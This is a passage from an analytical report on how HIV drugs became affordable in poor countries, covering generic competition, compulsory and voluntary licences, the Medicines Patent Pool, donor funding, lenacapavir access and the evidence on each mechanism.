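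The originators reacted within weeks. In March 2001 Bristol-Myers Squibb offered two of its drugs to sub-Saharan Africa for a dollar a day and agreed not to enforce its patent rights on stavudine there. Abbott then promised to sell two drugs in Africa at cost. Neither company had offered anything this specific before Cipla named a price, but protest was also at its height. Yale students were campaigning against their university, which held the stavudine patent, and in April the industry dropped its lawsuit against South Africa's medicines law. So much happened in three months that nobody can say how much of the change was due to competition and how much to embarrassment.

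### Doha, donors and Indian supply

A health ministry that wanted Cipla's pills still had to worry about patents at home and retaliation from abroad. In November 2001 ministers from the WTO's member states adopted the Doha Declaration, agreeing that governments should read TRIPS "in a manner supportive of WTO members' right to protect public health". The declaration confirmed governments' freedom over compulsory licences and parallel imports, and let the least-developed members put off granting or enforcing drug patents until at least 2016.

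The declaration gave officials a text to cite, though it did not change the wording of TRIPS. Twenty-six of the 32 least-developed members relied on the delay to authorise imports of generic HIV drugs. By 2010, more than 60 developing countries had used TRIPS flexibilities to buy cheaper medicines on a large scale.

African patients' access to HIV drugs depended more on the law in India, where the factories were, than on the law in their own countries. A patent in India could stop supply to dozens of countries that had no patent of their own. Some commentators at the time overlooked this when they argued that patents could not be the obstacle because companies had never patented many HIV drugs in much of Africa.

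By 2003 the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US President's programme for AIDS relief, were both in place. According to Baker, total spending on HIV in low- and middle-income countries rose from $4 billion in 2000 to $19.9 billion in 2016. Generics made up only 15 per cent of PEPFAR's HIV drugs in 2005 but 89 per cent in 2008, and buying them saved the programme an estimated $323 million over those four years. By 2008 generic makers, mostly Indian, supplied 95 per cent by volume of the HIV drugs that donors paid for.

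*Patent pooling to increase access to essential medicines* (Burrone, Gotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of people on HIV treatment rose from 611,000 in 2000 to 21.7 million in 2017. The table lists such counts beside the prices.

| Date | Treatment and seller | Price per person per year | People on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Three-drug combination, originators | $10,439 | 611,000 worldwide |
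| September 2000 to February 2001 | Three-drug combination, offered by Cipla | $800, then $350 | Few in Africa |
| 2010 | Older standard combination, generic makers | $67 | More than 5 million in developing countries |
| 2017 | TLD, generic makers | $75 | 21.7 million worldwide |
| Mid-2020s | TLD, generic makers | Under $45 | 32.1 million worldwide (2026) |

The small rise between 2010 and 2017 reflects a change of product. TLD is a better treatment than the combination it replaced.

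### Four elements, and how far anyone can separate them

Scholars of global health law call this history the "AIDS model" and identify four elements: governments used the law to compel sharing, generic companies in several countries made the drugs, patent owners granted voluntary licences, and international donors paid. They argue that these elements worked because they were combined. One way to test this is to ask what would probably have happened without each one.

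Legal compulsion played little part in the first fall in price. Cipla made its dollar-a-day offer nine months before the Doha Declaration, and needed no compulsory licence to make the drugs in India. The main wave of compulsory licensing came between 2004 and 2008, with 64 attempts to obtain licences worldwide, 53 of them for AIDS medicines. More than four in five succeeded, and some of the others ended in a price cut. Without compulsion, the older drugs would probably still have become cheap in countries where no patent blocked imports.

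The situation was different for newer drugs and in countries that did have patents. Brazil began granting drug patents in 1996, nine years before TRIPS required it to. At one point, three patented medicines out of the 17 in its AIDS programme took up 75 per cent of the programme's drug budget. This is a good comparison because the buyer and the disease were the same, although newer drugs may also cost more to make. Later, the licences for TLD excluded Colombia, and the originator asked for several thousand dollars per person per year. Colombia tried to negotiate and eventually issued a compulsory licence.

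Without a generic industry, countries would have had to rely on the originators' discounts. A decade after Cipla's offer, originators still quoted poorer countries $1,033 per person a year for standard treatment. At that price, drugs for 29 million people would cost $30 billion a year, 50% more than all the money now spent on AIDS in those countries. At today's price of $45, they cost about $1.3 billion. The originators' price might have been different in a world without generics. It might have been lower, because the originators who quoted $1,033 had little reason to compete for customers they had already lost, but without rivals they might also have charged more.

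The evidence that the drugs had to be made in several countries is weaker. Thailand, Brazil, South Africa and Uganda all made HIV drugs, and state factories in Thailand and Brazil helped those governments bargain. But donors bought mainly from India. Many competing manufacturers in one country may be enough, as long as that country's law allows them to operate. That arrangement is fragile, though, because India's parliament alone could have ended it.

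India's parliament changed the law in 2005, as TRIPS required, and companies could no longer freely copy every new drug. From then on, voluntary licences mattered most. The Medicines Patent Pool obtained one for dolutegravir, the main ingredient of TLD, in 2014. By the time the WHO listed the drug as essential in 2017, several generic makers had applied for approval of their versions. Without licences, patients would probably have stayed on older drugs for longer, or governments would have had to override the patents country by country. Burrone and colleagues, some of them from the pool, credit its licences with supplying 22 million patient-years of treatment by 2019. But the pool opened in 2010, when the standard combination already cost $67, so it cannot explain the earlier fall in price.

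Some "voluntary" licences were also granted under pressure. In South Africa, GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim widened their licences to settle campaigners' competition-law complaint. Other companies offered licences when a government threatened a compulsory one or when patients challenged a patent. If a company licenses its drug to avoid a worse outcome, the threat and the licence are parts of the same cause, so adding up their separate effects would be double counting.

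A comparison with hepatitis C helps show the effect of funding. The Medicines Patent Pool also licensed hepatitis C drugs, and generic versions became available. But Burrone and colleagues found that at first only patients who paid privately bought them, because no large donor or public programme existed. The market was therefore small. Governments in some countries later set up programmes, partly because the price had fallen.

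Funding and prices also affected each other. At $10,439 per person, drugs for the five million people on treatment in 2010 would have cost $52 billion a year, which no donor would have paid. Baker calls cheap generics a "necessary precondition" for the rise in funding. Donors' bulk orders then gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories and compete harder, and prices fell further. Because of this loop, historians can't say how many of the patients treated were saved by Cipla and how many by PEPFAR.

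### What patients and campaigners did

People living with HIV organized and put pressure on every part of this system. In November 1999 three groups, including Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), gathered 350 people from 50 countries in Amsterdam to discuss patents and prices, which had until then been a subject for trade lawyers. They took their proposals to the WTO meeting in Seattle a few days later. MSF put the money from its Nobel Peace Prize into the campaign. At the AIDS conference in Durban in 2000, South Africa's Treatment Action Campaign led a march for access to HIV drugs.

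Campaigners also did slower, technical work. They pressed the WHO to check the quality of generic medicines, which made it easier for UN agencies to buy them. When India rewrote its patent law, they won strict tests for what counts as an invention and a rule that anyone could oppose a patent. Patients then used that rule to block patents on several HIV drugs. Love proposed a patent pool in 2002, eight years before one opened.

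't Hoen concludes that civil society drove most of the important policy changes of the past 25 years. She and Baker both worked in the movement, and participants tend to see their own part most clearly. Cipla also had a commercial incentive, since it could expect a large new market whatever the protesters did. The movement's influence is easiest to show where a decision followed a specific campaign. Yale, for example, renegotiated its licence with Bristol-Myers Squibb under pressure from students and researchers. It is harder to show how much protest influenced the US Congress's decision to fund PEPFAR.

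Baker describes a split among campaigners from the mid-2000s over voluntary licences. Some saw the licences as a quick way to get drugs to most patients. Others thought they helped companies keep control and drew effort away from challenging the patents.

### Lenacapavir

Gilead's lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, is a new test of the system. In a trial among African women, none of the 2,134 who received it acquired HIV, compared with 55 of the 3,204 who took daily pills. Gilead has charged more than $40,000 a year for the drug in North America and Europe when it is used to treat people who already have HIV. Outside researchers estimated that it would cost about $100 a year to make at first, and as little as $40 in large volumes.

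In October 2024 Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licenses to sell the drug in 120 countries. Gilead said it signed the licenses eight months before regulators approved the drug, so that generics would arrive early, according to ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026).

Gilead chose the countries itself. It had licensed six earlier HIV drugs through the Medicines Patent Pool, but this time it dealt with the manufacturers directly. According to 't Hoen, the licences bar the six manufacturers from supplying many middle-income countries even if a government there issues a compulsory licence, and a licence from the pool would not have contained that restriction. These manufacturers are also the best prepared to make the drug. A government in an excluded country could still override the patent, but it would have to find another manufacturer and wait for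 it to learn to make the drug.

Make Medicines Affordable's *A pathway is not access* (2026) lists 14 Latin American countries that the licences leave out, including Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Researchers who studied the terms estimated that 23 per cent of new infections occur in the excluded middle-income countries. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Peru had all hosted trials of lenacapavir, but according to Royo Gual (2026), Brazil, Mexico and Peru had received no doses as of August 2026. MSF urged governments to step in if Gilead would not widen access (allAfrica, 2026). Gilead (2026) has since announced a partnership with the Pan American Health Organization to bring the drug to the region, and campaigners have asked for its terms. Gilead has kept control of the price in these more profitable markets.

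Inside the 120 countries, access came unusually fast. *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that American regulators approved the first generic, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, 16 months after Gilead's own product. By contrast, the older preventive pill took three years to get from American approval to sub-Saharan Africa, and another five to become widely used there, according to NPR's *The drug lenacapavir is a mighty weapon against HIV* (2026). The licence was part of the reason, but Unitaid, an international health agency, and two partner organisations also gave Dr. Reddy's money, technical help and advice on getting approval.

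The first doses of generic lenacapavir reached Zambia on 25 November 2026. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced that further deliveries would reach Uganda within days and Zimbabwe in early 2027. A second manufacturer, Hetero, has begun shipping an initial 300,000 vials to the same three countries, according to XOL Africa's *Hetero begins African rollout of generic HIV prevention drug lenacapavir* (2026). The expected price is $40 per person per year.

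By October 2026, before any generic arrived, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, according to UNAIDS. South Africa's programme began in June, and 55,123 people had started the drug by 7 September, according to health department figures in allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Unitaid's *Generic lenacapavir set to expand access to HIV prevention in Zambia* (2026) describes demand as far greater than Gilead's supply.

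These numbers are still small compared with the epidemic. In the trials, about 40 people at high risk had to receive the drug for a year to prevent one infection. If everyone in the UNAIDS count faced a similar risk and kept up the injections, they would avoid about 4,400 infections a year, compared with 1.3 million new infections worldwide in 2023. To prevent 100,000 a year, health services would have to reach about four million people at high risk. The drug would cost $160 million at the generic price, a modest sum in global health. But finding those people and giving them an injection every six months would take working health services, and donors cut much of the funding for these in 2025.

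### When the payer leaves

International HIV aid fell by 18 per cent in 2025, according to UNAIDS, as the United States cut its foreign aid. The patents, licences and generic factories remained, and standard treatment still cost under $45 a year. The year therefore gives a rough idea of how much low drug prices can achieve when a major donor cuts funding.

Prevention suffered most. Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026), which draws on the UNAIDS data, reports that in the countries that supplied figures, about 446,000 fewer people received preventive HIV drugs in 2025 than in 2024. Use of these drugs fell by 59 per cent among sex workers and by 17 per cent among gay men and other men who have sex with men. Male circumcisions, which lower men's risk of infection, fell by 53 per cent in the priority countries. Testing for advanced HIV disease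 fell by 35 per cent in six countries.

Treatment has held up better. About 32.1 million of the 40 million people with HIV are on it, and UNAIDS says treatment services are still expanding, though slowly and unevenly. But fewer people are getting tested or starting treatment, so the total may not yet reflect problems that will appear later. UNAIDS warns that the worst effects of the cuts may be still to come.

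The low price of the pills helps to explain both results. The drugs account for roughly one-fifteenth of all spending on AIDS in poorer countries. Most of the rest goes on things such as nurses, tests, transport and outreach. A government that loses its donors may keep buying pills for existing patients, but it will struggle to replace the people who find new patients. In one survey of civil society organisations, more than 80 per cent were working at less than half their capacity by the end of 2025. Bartlett (2026), in *South Africa rolls out game-changing HIV shot amid funding shortfalls*, describes the same mismatch at the launch of lenacapavir, a better drug that arrived just as aid was shrinking. A country given a powerful AI model for free could face a similar problem if it had no money for computers, electricity or trained staff.

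Other governments cannot easily fill the gap. Foreign donors provide 98 per cent of HIV funding in Nigeria, 94 per cent in Mozambique and 80 per cent in Uganda, and in many affected countries debt payments are two or three times government spending on health.

These figures compare one year with the year before, so they do not isolate the effect of the cuts. Hostile laws also drove some people away from clinics, and clinics that lost staff may have recorded fewer of the patients they did see. Still, the size and timing of the falls make the cuts the most likely main cause. Their effect on deaths can still only be estimated with models. UNAIDS estimates that governments could avert 3.2 million infections and 1.3 million deaths by 2030 if they keep the commitments in their new political declaration, but this is a forecast of the benefit of keeping those commitments, not an estimate of the harm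 done by the cuts.

### How much one case can prove

Health workers in very poor countries have delivered complex lifelong treatment to tens of millions of people, which refutes the claim that it could not be done. Cheap copies in poor countries did not end HIV research either. Gilead developed lenacapavir after generics had supplied those countries for years. Rich countries kept paying much higher prices, and Baker notes that a close equivalent of the $75 treatment could cost $54,876 a year in the United States.

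But all four elements were present in the HIV case, so researchers can learn little from it about which ones were necessary. They also need cases in which one was missing. Hepatitis C treatment at first lacked a payer, and Brazil lacks a licence for lenacapavir, and in both cases few patients got the drug. These cases support the four-element account but can't confirm it, because they differ from early HIV treatment in so many other ways. People also study HIV treatment because it turned out well, so any feature of it can look like a reason for its success.

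Some of the circumstances that made HIV treatment affordable were rare. The drugs were pills and easy to copy. India had a large drug industry and did not grant product patents on medicines until 2005. HIV also killed people in rich countries, so patients there had already learned to fight drug companies and governments by the time African patients needed allies. The same institutions existed when COVID-19 vaccines appeared, but companies and rich governments did not repeat the arrangement.

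Even with these advantages, treatment took 14 years from the Vancouver announcement to reach five million people in developing countries. HIV drugs from 1996 were still useful in 2010, but a country that waited 14 years for an AI model would get one that was long obsolete.

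## Statistical studies: which mechanisms lowered prices and widened supply

Economists and legal scholars have tried to separate the effects of each mechanism by comparing many drugs across many countries, because the history of HIV treatment alone cannot show how much each one contributed. Understanding how a monopolist sets a price makes their results easier to assess.

### A market of a hundred patients

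Suppose a hundred people in one country need a drug. Ten can pay $1,000 for a course of treatment and ninety can pay $50. A course costs $40 to make. If the company charges $1,000, it sells ten courses at a profit of $960 each and earns $9,600. If it charges $50, it sells a hundred courses at a profit of $10 each and earns $1,000. So it charges $1,000, and ninety people go without the drug even though they could have paid more than it costs to make.

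If several manufacturers are allowed to sell the drug, each can win customers by undercutting the others until the price is close to $40. All hundred patients then get treatment. The original company loses nearly all of the $9,600 that was supposed to repay its research.

If patients pay for themselves, a price cut of 70 per cent, to $300, saves the ten money but gets the drug to nobody else, because $300 is still six times what the ninety can pay. A health ministry with a fixed budget of $10,000 could buy 33 courses at $300 instead of ten at $1,000. A study that finds lower prices has therefore not shown that more people were treated.

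Tiered pricing between countries does not help the ninety either, because they live in the same country as the ten. If the company set its price by what the average patient can pay, it would charge $145. The ninety could not afford that, and the company would earn only $1,050, so it would rather charge $1,000. To reach the ninety, it would have to sell cheaply only to the poor, perhaps through public clinics, and keep the cheap pills out of private pharmacies. Brazil and South Africa have this problem on a large scale because their incomes are very unequal.

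### Counting compulsory licences

*TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of compulsory licences, with 149 instances between 2001 and 2024. An instance could be a government's announcement that it meant to issue a licence, a formal request for one, or the licence itself. Governments issued a licence in 91 instances, or 61 per cent. Nine were still pending, and the other 49 ended without a licence.

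In 23 of those 49 cases, the patent holder made an offer that improved access: 14 discounts, eight voluntary licences and one donation. So 114 of the 140 cases that had ended produced either a compulsory licence or an offer.

That success rate of about four in five needs some caution. Dunn and colleagues count a licence as executed once a government has issued it, whether or not anyone then bought the drug. They also cannot tell whether a company would have cut its price anyway. On the other hand, their count would miss any company that lowered its price after a private hint from a minister.

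Studies disagree even on the number of licences. *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* ('t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) found 100 instances from 2001 to 2016, while the newer study found 113 for the same years. Most of the earlier study's cases attracted little publicity. Agencies that bought HIV drugs wanted an assurance that nobody would sue their suppliers, and governments gave it as part of routine purchasing. CSIS found the largest surge during the COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 to 2022, whereas Dunn and colleagues found that activity was highest between 2003 and 2008. The two groups probably differ over what counts as an event.

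Governments now issue a smaller share of the licences that come up. They issued 70 per cent of those that came up before 2017, but only 12 of the 36 that came up from 2017 to 2024. Nine of those 36 are still pending, and excluding them raises the rate only to 44 per cent. Rich countries' share of cases rose from 15 per cent in the decade to 2014 to 54 per cent in the decade after, and the drugs are now more often for cancer or rare diseases than for HIV. Six cases between 2019 and 2024, for example, concerned Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs, for which the company charges hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient per year in many rich countries. Two of those cases ended in discounts, and none has yet produced a licence.

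Campaigners who ask for a licence rarely get one. Of 32 cases that began with a civil society campaign, three led to a licence and eight to a discount or donation.

The record looks weaker still in *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals in high income countries*, a comparative study that identified 45 episodes, 24 of them in the United States. Only three were clearly associated with a price discount. But high prices prompted only 24 per cent of the petitions outside the United States, so an episode without a discount was not necessarily a failure.

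### How far prices fell

*Access to medicines after TRIPS* (Urias and Ramani, 2020) reviewed the evidence on prices. According to *TRIPS to Where?* (Mermelstein and Stevens, 2021), a survey of research on drug licensing, the review drew on 16 studies of 24 compulsory licences, mostly for HIV drugs, that eight countries issued between 2003 and 2012. Prices were 66.2 to 73.9 per cent lower after the licence than before it.

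The size of the price cut seems to depend on who supplies the drug. In slides on the review, Urias (2021) gives an average fall of 65 to 66.8 per cent for the ten drugs that local companies made. *Access to medicines after TRIPS* concludes that a government will probably get a bigger reduction by buying on the international market. That fits the experience with HIV drugs, where large Indian factories undercut smaller producers elsewhere. A government that wants to build up its own drug industry may still accept a higher price from a local manufacturer.

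Individual countries have reported large savings. *Examples of compulsory licensing for pharmaceuticals worldwide*, a list by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Malaysia's monthly cost per HIV patient fell by about 81 per cent after a licence in 2003. Mermelstein and Stevens cite an estimate that Thailand saved about $370 million over five years on seven drugs for HIV and cancer.

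All these figures compare prices before and after a licence, so they include the effects of everything else that changed in between. HIV drugs were getting cheaper almost everywhere in those years. Economists address this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the price of a drug falls from $1,000 to $300 in a country that issues a licence, and from $900 to $500 over the same period in similar countries that do not. The first price fell by $700 and the second by $400, so the estimated effect of the licence is a $300 reduction. This estimate is valid only if the two prices would have fallen by the same amount without the licence. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the prices moved together in the years before the licence.

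Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger (2026), in *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*, applied the method to 39 licences for 21 HIV drugs. They compared 11 countries that issued licences with 61 others, using quarterly sales from 2002 to 2022. Prices fell by 0.19 standard deviations and sales rose by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers is spread, so these results do not translate into percentages and cannot be compared with the 66 to 74 per cent. They still support the view that licences lowered prices and increased use. Sales rose slowly, over about eight years.

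The size of the effect is much less certain. The plausible range for the price fall runs from 0.02 to 0.36 standard deviations. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences, and without Thailand the rise in sales shrinks to 0.10, which could be due to chance. Martin‐Bassols and colleagues also had data only on sales through pharmacies and hospitals, which leaves out the central government purchasing and donor programmes that supply many of the poorest patients. And if a company reacted to Thailand's licence by cutting its prices in neighbouring countries too, the comparison would make the licence look less effective than it was.

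Lower prices may not increase the number of patients treated. Dongmei Wang (2026), in *Pharmaceutical access in medical security systems and health policy mobilization*, followed 103 low- and middle-income WTO members from 2001 to 2024 and found no evidence that HIV licences significantly raised the share of people on treatment. Countries with low coverage were more likely to use licences in the first place, which could hide a benefit. A licence for a drug that patients need when their first treatment fails would also save lives without adding to the number treated.

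*What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a systematic review, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It found that compulsory licences, or even the threat of them, lowered prices and increased coverage, though this finding rests on few studies. There is even less evidence on parallel imports. Most of those studies found smaller savings, and all of them looked at trade within the European Union.

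### The special licence for export

Countries have rarely used the WTO's 2003 rules for importing medicines made under another country's compulsory licence. Dunn and colleagues found five recorded instances, and only one led to a licence. In that case, Canada authorised exports of a three-drug HIV pill to Rwanda in 2007. The process took nearly four years.

The other four also involved Canada, including a paired request in which Bolivia sought COVID-19 vaccines. None got past a requirement in Canadian law that the government first add the product to an official list. TRIPS contains no such requirement; the Canadian parliament added it to a procedure that was already difficult.

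Five attempts to use the export procedure in two decades do not show that countries had no need for imports, because for years buyers could order older drugs from India. That route is closing as India grants patents on newer drugs. A country that cannot make a new drug, and that no voluntary licence covers, may now depend on the export procedure, which has worked once.

### The Medicines Patent Pool: many licences, fewer launches

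Most generic HIV drugs reach patients without a compulsory licence. In a study by Beall and Attaran, cited by Mermelstein and Stevens, voluntary licences appeared to cover more than 78 per cent of the volume of generic purchases and compulsory licences 0.25 per cent. The study covered only purchases for which researchers could estimate which patents applied. The figures show which legal permission applied to each purchase, but not whether companies granted voluntary licences under threat.

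The Medicines Patent Pool is the best-studied source of voluntary licences. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) examined 173 products for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. Using difference-in-differences, it found that when a product entered the pool for a country, the chance that at least one generic company held a licence there rose by 66 percentage points. For products outside the pool, the average chance was 13 per cent.

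The pool might have chosen drugs that generic companies already wanted. To test this, Galasso and Schankerman used the list of 83 products that the pool set out to license in 2010. The pool opened negotiations for all of them but licensed fewer than two in five. They compared the products the pool licensed with those it did not and found almost the same result, a rise of 60 points.

The study also examined which countries the licences covered. Patent owners often use the World Bank's income categories to decide which countries to include, so two countries with nearly equal incomes can be treated very differently. Among countries within $500 of the line between lower and upper middle income, the pool's licences covered 56 per cent of the cases below the line and 18 per cent of those above it. Since the countries were otherwise similar, which side of the line they fell on was close to chance,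 and this comparison again showed that the pool greatly increased licensing.

But a licence is only permission to sell. Galasso and Schankerman estimated the chance that a generic company actually launched a product:

| | Outside the pool | In the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a generic company holds a licence | 11% | 84% |
| Chance that a licence leads to a launch | 62% | 12% |
| Chance of a generic launch | 7% | 10% |

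The reason is how the pool grants licences. A generic company that deals directly with a patent owner asks for a licence only in the few countries where it expects to make money, and then sells in most of them. The pool gives it one standard licence for perhaps a hundred countries, but the company may still launch only where it sees a profit, so patients in the other countries don't get the drug even though a company is licensed to supply it.

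After a product entered the pool, its patent owner also tended to withdraw from markets before generic versions arrived, so in the first years the chance that any company was selling it in a given country fell by about five percentage points. Later, the volume sold rose by about 61 per cent while total revenue hardly changed, which implies that the average price fell by nearly 40 per cent.

These estimates of launches and sales cover only 32 countries, most of them middle-income. They leave out sub-Saharan Africa, where donors buy HIV drugs in bulk and generic companies have the most reason to launch. Many of the licences were also less than five years old. In the final version, published in 2024, Galasso and Schankerman still conclude that the pool increased launches and sales by much less than it increased licensing.

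In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, Lucy Xiaolu Wang (2019) studied drug purchases by governments and health agencies, including donor-funded ones. She writes in The Conversation that her data covered more than 100 countries from 2000 to 2017. The Medicines Patent Pool raised the generic share of the drugs supplied by about seven percentage points. The rise was larger where patents were in force and smaller in sub-Saharan Africa, where generics already dominated.

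Wang also found slightly more research after a drug entered the pool. Companies outside the pool ran more trials combining the pool's drugs with others, and the originators in the pool put more effort into new compounds. This is evidence against the fear that cheap licences for poor countries discourage invention, at least when the patent owner has agreed to the terms. We can infer little from it about licences that governments impose.

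Mermelstein and Stevens also describe some direct evidence on patients, from a study by Simmons and colleagues of hepatitis C licences, some from the pool and some directly from companies. In the countries covered, about 54 more people were treated for every 1,000 diagnosed, and the effect grew over time. The gain is modest for a disease that the drugs can cure, which fits the slow start that hepatitis C treatment had without large donors.

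The terms of a licence affect how much prices fall. *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines*, a 2026 review, notes that a company's own licences may go to one manufacturer or a small group, whereas the pool's are open to several. *Projected savings through public health voluntary licences of HIV drugs* (Juneja, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that strong price competition usually began once five or more generic versions were on the market. The price of tenofovir, a common HIV drug, fell from $223 per person per year in 2011 to $56 in 2015, after the pool had licensed it.

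### What the pool says it has saved

Juneja and colleagues, some of whom worked for the pool, estimated that its HIV licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on running it. They took the price originators charged developing countries, subtracted the expected generic price, and multiplied the difference by the number of people likely to take each drug.

Juneja and colleagues were careful not to credit the pool for countries that companies had already licensed on their own. ViiV, for example, had covered 67 countries before its agreement with the pool, and generic companies could supply 131 afterwards, so the researchers counted only the additional 64.

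In another respect the estimate is generous, because it assumes that without the pool just as many people would have taken the same drugs at the originators' prices. Many health ministries would more likely have kept patients on older drugs, so part of the $2.3 billion is money nobody would have spent, and the benefit in those countries was better treatment. A later model by Morin and colleagues, described by Mermelstein and Stevens, allowed for the effect of price on what governments buy. It put the savings from the HIV drug dolutegravir at more than $3 billion between 2017 and 2032 and predicted about 152,000 fewer deaths, with a range from 35,000 to 313,000.

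Wang, whose estimate did not come from the pool, put the gain to buyers between 2010 and 2017 at $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, more than twenty times the $33 million she gave for the pool's running costs over those years. Galasso and Schankerman could value only a handful of older licences and arrived at $27 million, which they call an extreme lower bound. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, mainly because they cover different drugs, countries and years, but none clearly shows the pool costing more than it delivers.

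In March 2026 the Medicines Patent Pool (2026) told negotiators at the WHO that it had helped deliver more than 52 billion doses, prevented about 1.9 million deaths and saved $2.3 billion. The number of doses measures how much its licensees sold. Some patients would have received generics without the pool, so its own contribution must be smaller. The figure for deaths is about twelve times what Morin and colleagues predicted for dolutegravir. The pool has licensed many other products, but the statement does not explain how the figure was calculated.

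### A model of pools for complex products

While an ordinary pill may depend on one company's patents, a vaccine or an antibody treatment can depend on patents held by several companies and universities, and a manufacturer needs permission from all of them. Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) built an economic model of what a patent pool could do in such cases.

A simplified example shows the basic mechanism. Suppose generic companies pass on to buyers every dollar they pay in royalties, and that buyers would take 12 million courses of a treatment if the royalty were zero. Each extra dollar of royalty per course reduces sales by one million courses. Two companies own patents that every manufacturer needs, and each sets its royalty separately. Each earns the most by charging $4 per course when the other also charges $4. The total royalty is then $8, sales are 4 million courses,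 and the two owners together earn $32 million.

A pool could charge a single royalty of $4 for both patents. Sales would double to 8 million courses, and the owners would still earn $32 million. When they set their royalties separately, each ignores how its own royalty reduces the other's sales, so both charge too much.

The problem gets worse as the number of owners grows. With five owners, the separate royalties would total $10, only 2 million courses would be sold, and the owners would earn $20 million. A pool could pay them the same by charging $2 and selling 10 million courses. Versaevel and colleagues developed a model in which the gain to buyers increases more than proportionally as the patents become more fragmented. They require the pool to leave owners at least as well off as separate licensing would, so that joining does not weaken the incentive to invent.

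In the model, a patent pool can be worth more for complex products than for simple pills, provided that somebody also transfers the know-how. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet tested it on the sales of a complex product. Each patent owner has to agree to join the pool, and the owner of an essential patent could hold out for more money.

### Tiered pricing and generic competition

Researchers have fewer good data on tiered pricing. Juneja and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Waning and colleagues found that the reduced prices originators offered developing countries for HIV drugs were between 23 and 498 per cent higher than the prices of generic equivalents.

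This simple comparison favours generics because companies choose to copy the drugs that many people need, so it does not show what would happen with a drug that few people use. The pool faced this problem with valganciclovir, which treats an infection that can blind people with AIDS. The market was too small to attract competing manufacturers, so the pool negotiated with Roche for a lower price and an option to license the patent later. Juneja and colleagues also found an exception among the widely used drugs. The originator's price for lopinavir with ritonavir, an HIV combination, was below the generic price.

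A discounted price can also be far too high for the buyer. Assefa and colleagues, whose work Mermelstein and Stevens summarise, studied seven African countries where Gilead offered its hepatitis C drugs under tiered prices and voluntary licences. To treat everyone who needed the drugs, South Africa would have had to increase its yearly health budget by 4 per cent, and Cameroon by about 400 per cent. Most of that difference reflects the number of infected people and the size of each budget, which a company does not take into account when it sets one price for a whole group of countries.

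Tiered pricing therefore works best as a fallback. It can bring a drug to a country quickly when no other manufacturer is ready to supply it, but where demand is large, competition has usually lowered prices further and kept them down.

### Paying in advance: the pneumococcal vaccine

Licences and discounts apply to products that somebody already makes. A company considering a new factory to supply poor countries faces the risk that, after it has built the factory, buyers will bargain the price down to the cost of production and it will never recover the cost of the factory. An advance market commitment is meant to remove that risk by fixing the terms before construction starts.

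The main test concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put $1.5 billion into a fund to subsidize the vaccines. Manufacturers received $7 for each of the first doses, half of it from the fund. In return they promised to keep supplying the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The fund could subsidize about 430 million doses, enough for some 143 million children at three doses per child.

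The donors divided the money according to how many doses each company promised to make. The target was 200 million doses a year. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 per cent of the target, so each was entitled to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

By 2020 the vaccine had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. Few people dispute that the vaccine did a great deal of good, but there is disagreement about how much of that good the commitment caused. Médecins Sans Frontières and other critics pointed out that GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines for rich countries before the scheme began. In their view, donors paid a large subsidy to two profitable companies for products that already existed, and could have bargained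 for a lower price.

Supporters reply that the commitment was meant to get factories built as well as to encourage research. Kremer, Levin and Snyder compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which came into use at about the same time without one. In the countries that Gavi supports, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did.

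That evidence is useful, but it rests on one pair of vaccines, which may have differed in demand, price and ease of manufacture. Kremer had also helped to develop the idea of advance commitments. Because donors ran a single worldwide scheme, researchers have no similar countries without it to use as a comparison. The critics' case on price gained some support when the Serum Institute of India offered its own vaccine for $2 a dose, though the promise of a guaranteed market may have helped to attract the company.

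### How the mechanisms compare

Researchers measured the effects in the table on different products and with different methods, so a larger number does not mean a better mechanism.

| Mechanism | Measured effect | Quality of evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | Prices 66–74% lower afterwards; a smaller, uncertain effect when set against comparison countries; offers from patent holders in 23 of 49 cases without a licence | Fair on the direction, weak on the size; mostly HIV drugs, with Thailand prominent | A government willing to act, a manufacturer able to supply, and someone to pay |
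| Special licence for export | One use, which took nearly four years | Good evidence that countries rarely use it; none on its effect on prices | Simple rules in the exporting country |
| Medicines Patent Pool | Chance of a licence up from 11% to 84%, and of a generic launch from 7% to 10%; generic share of supply up about seven points | Good for licensing; fair for supply, with few sales data from Africa | A willing patent owner, a country that the licence covers, and a market worth entering |
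| Pool for complex products | Lower total royalties and higher sales | Theory only | All essential patent owners join, and someone transfers the know-how |
| Tiered pricing | Originators' discounted HIV drugs cost 23–498% more than generics | Weak; simple price comparisons | Markets that stay separate; most useful where demand is too small for competition |
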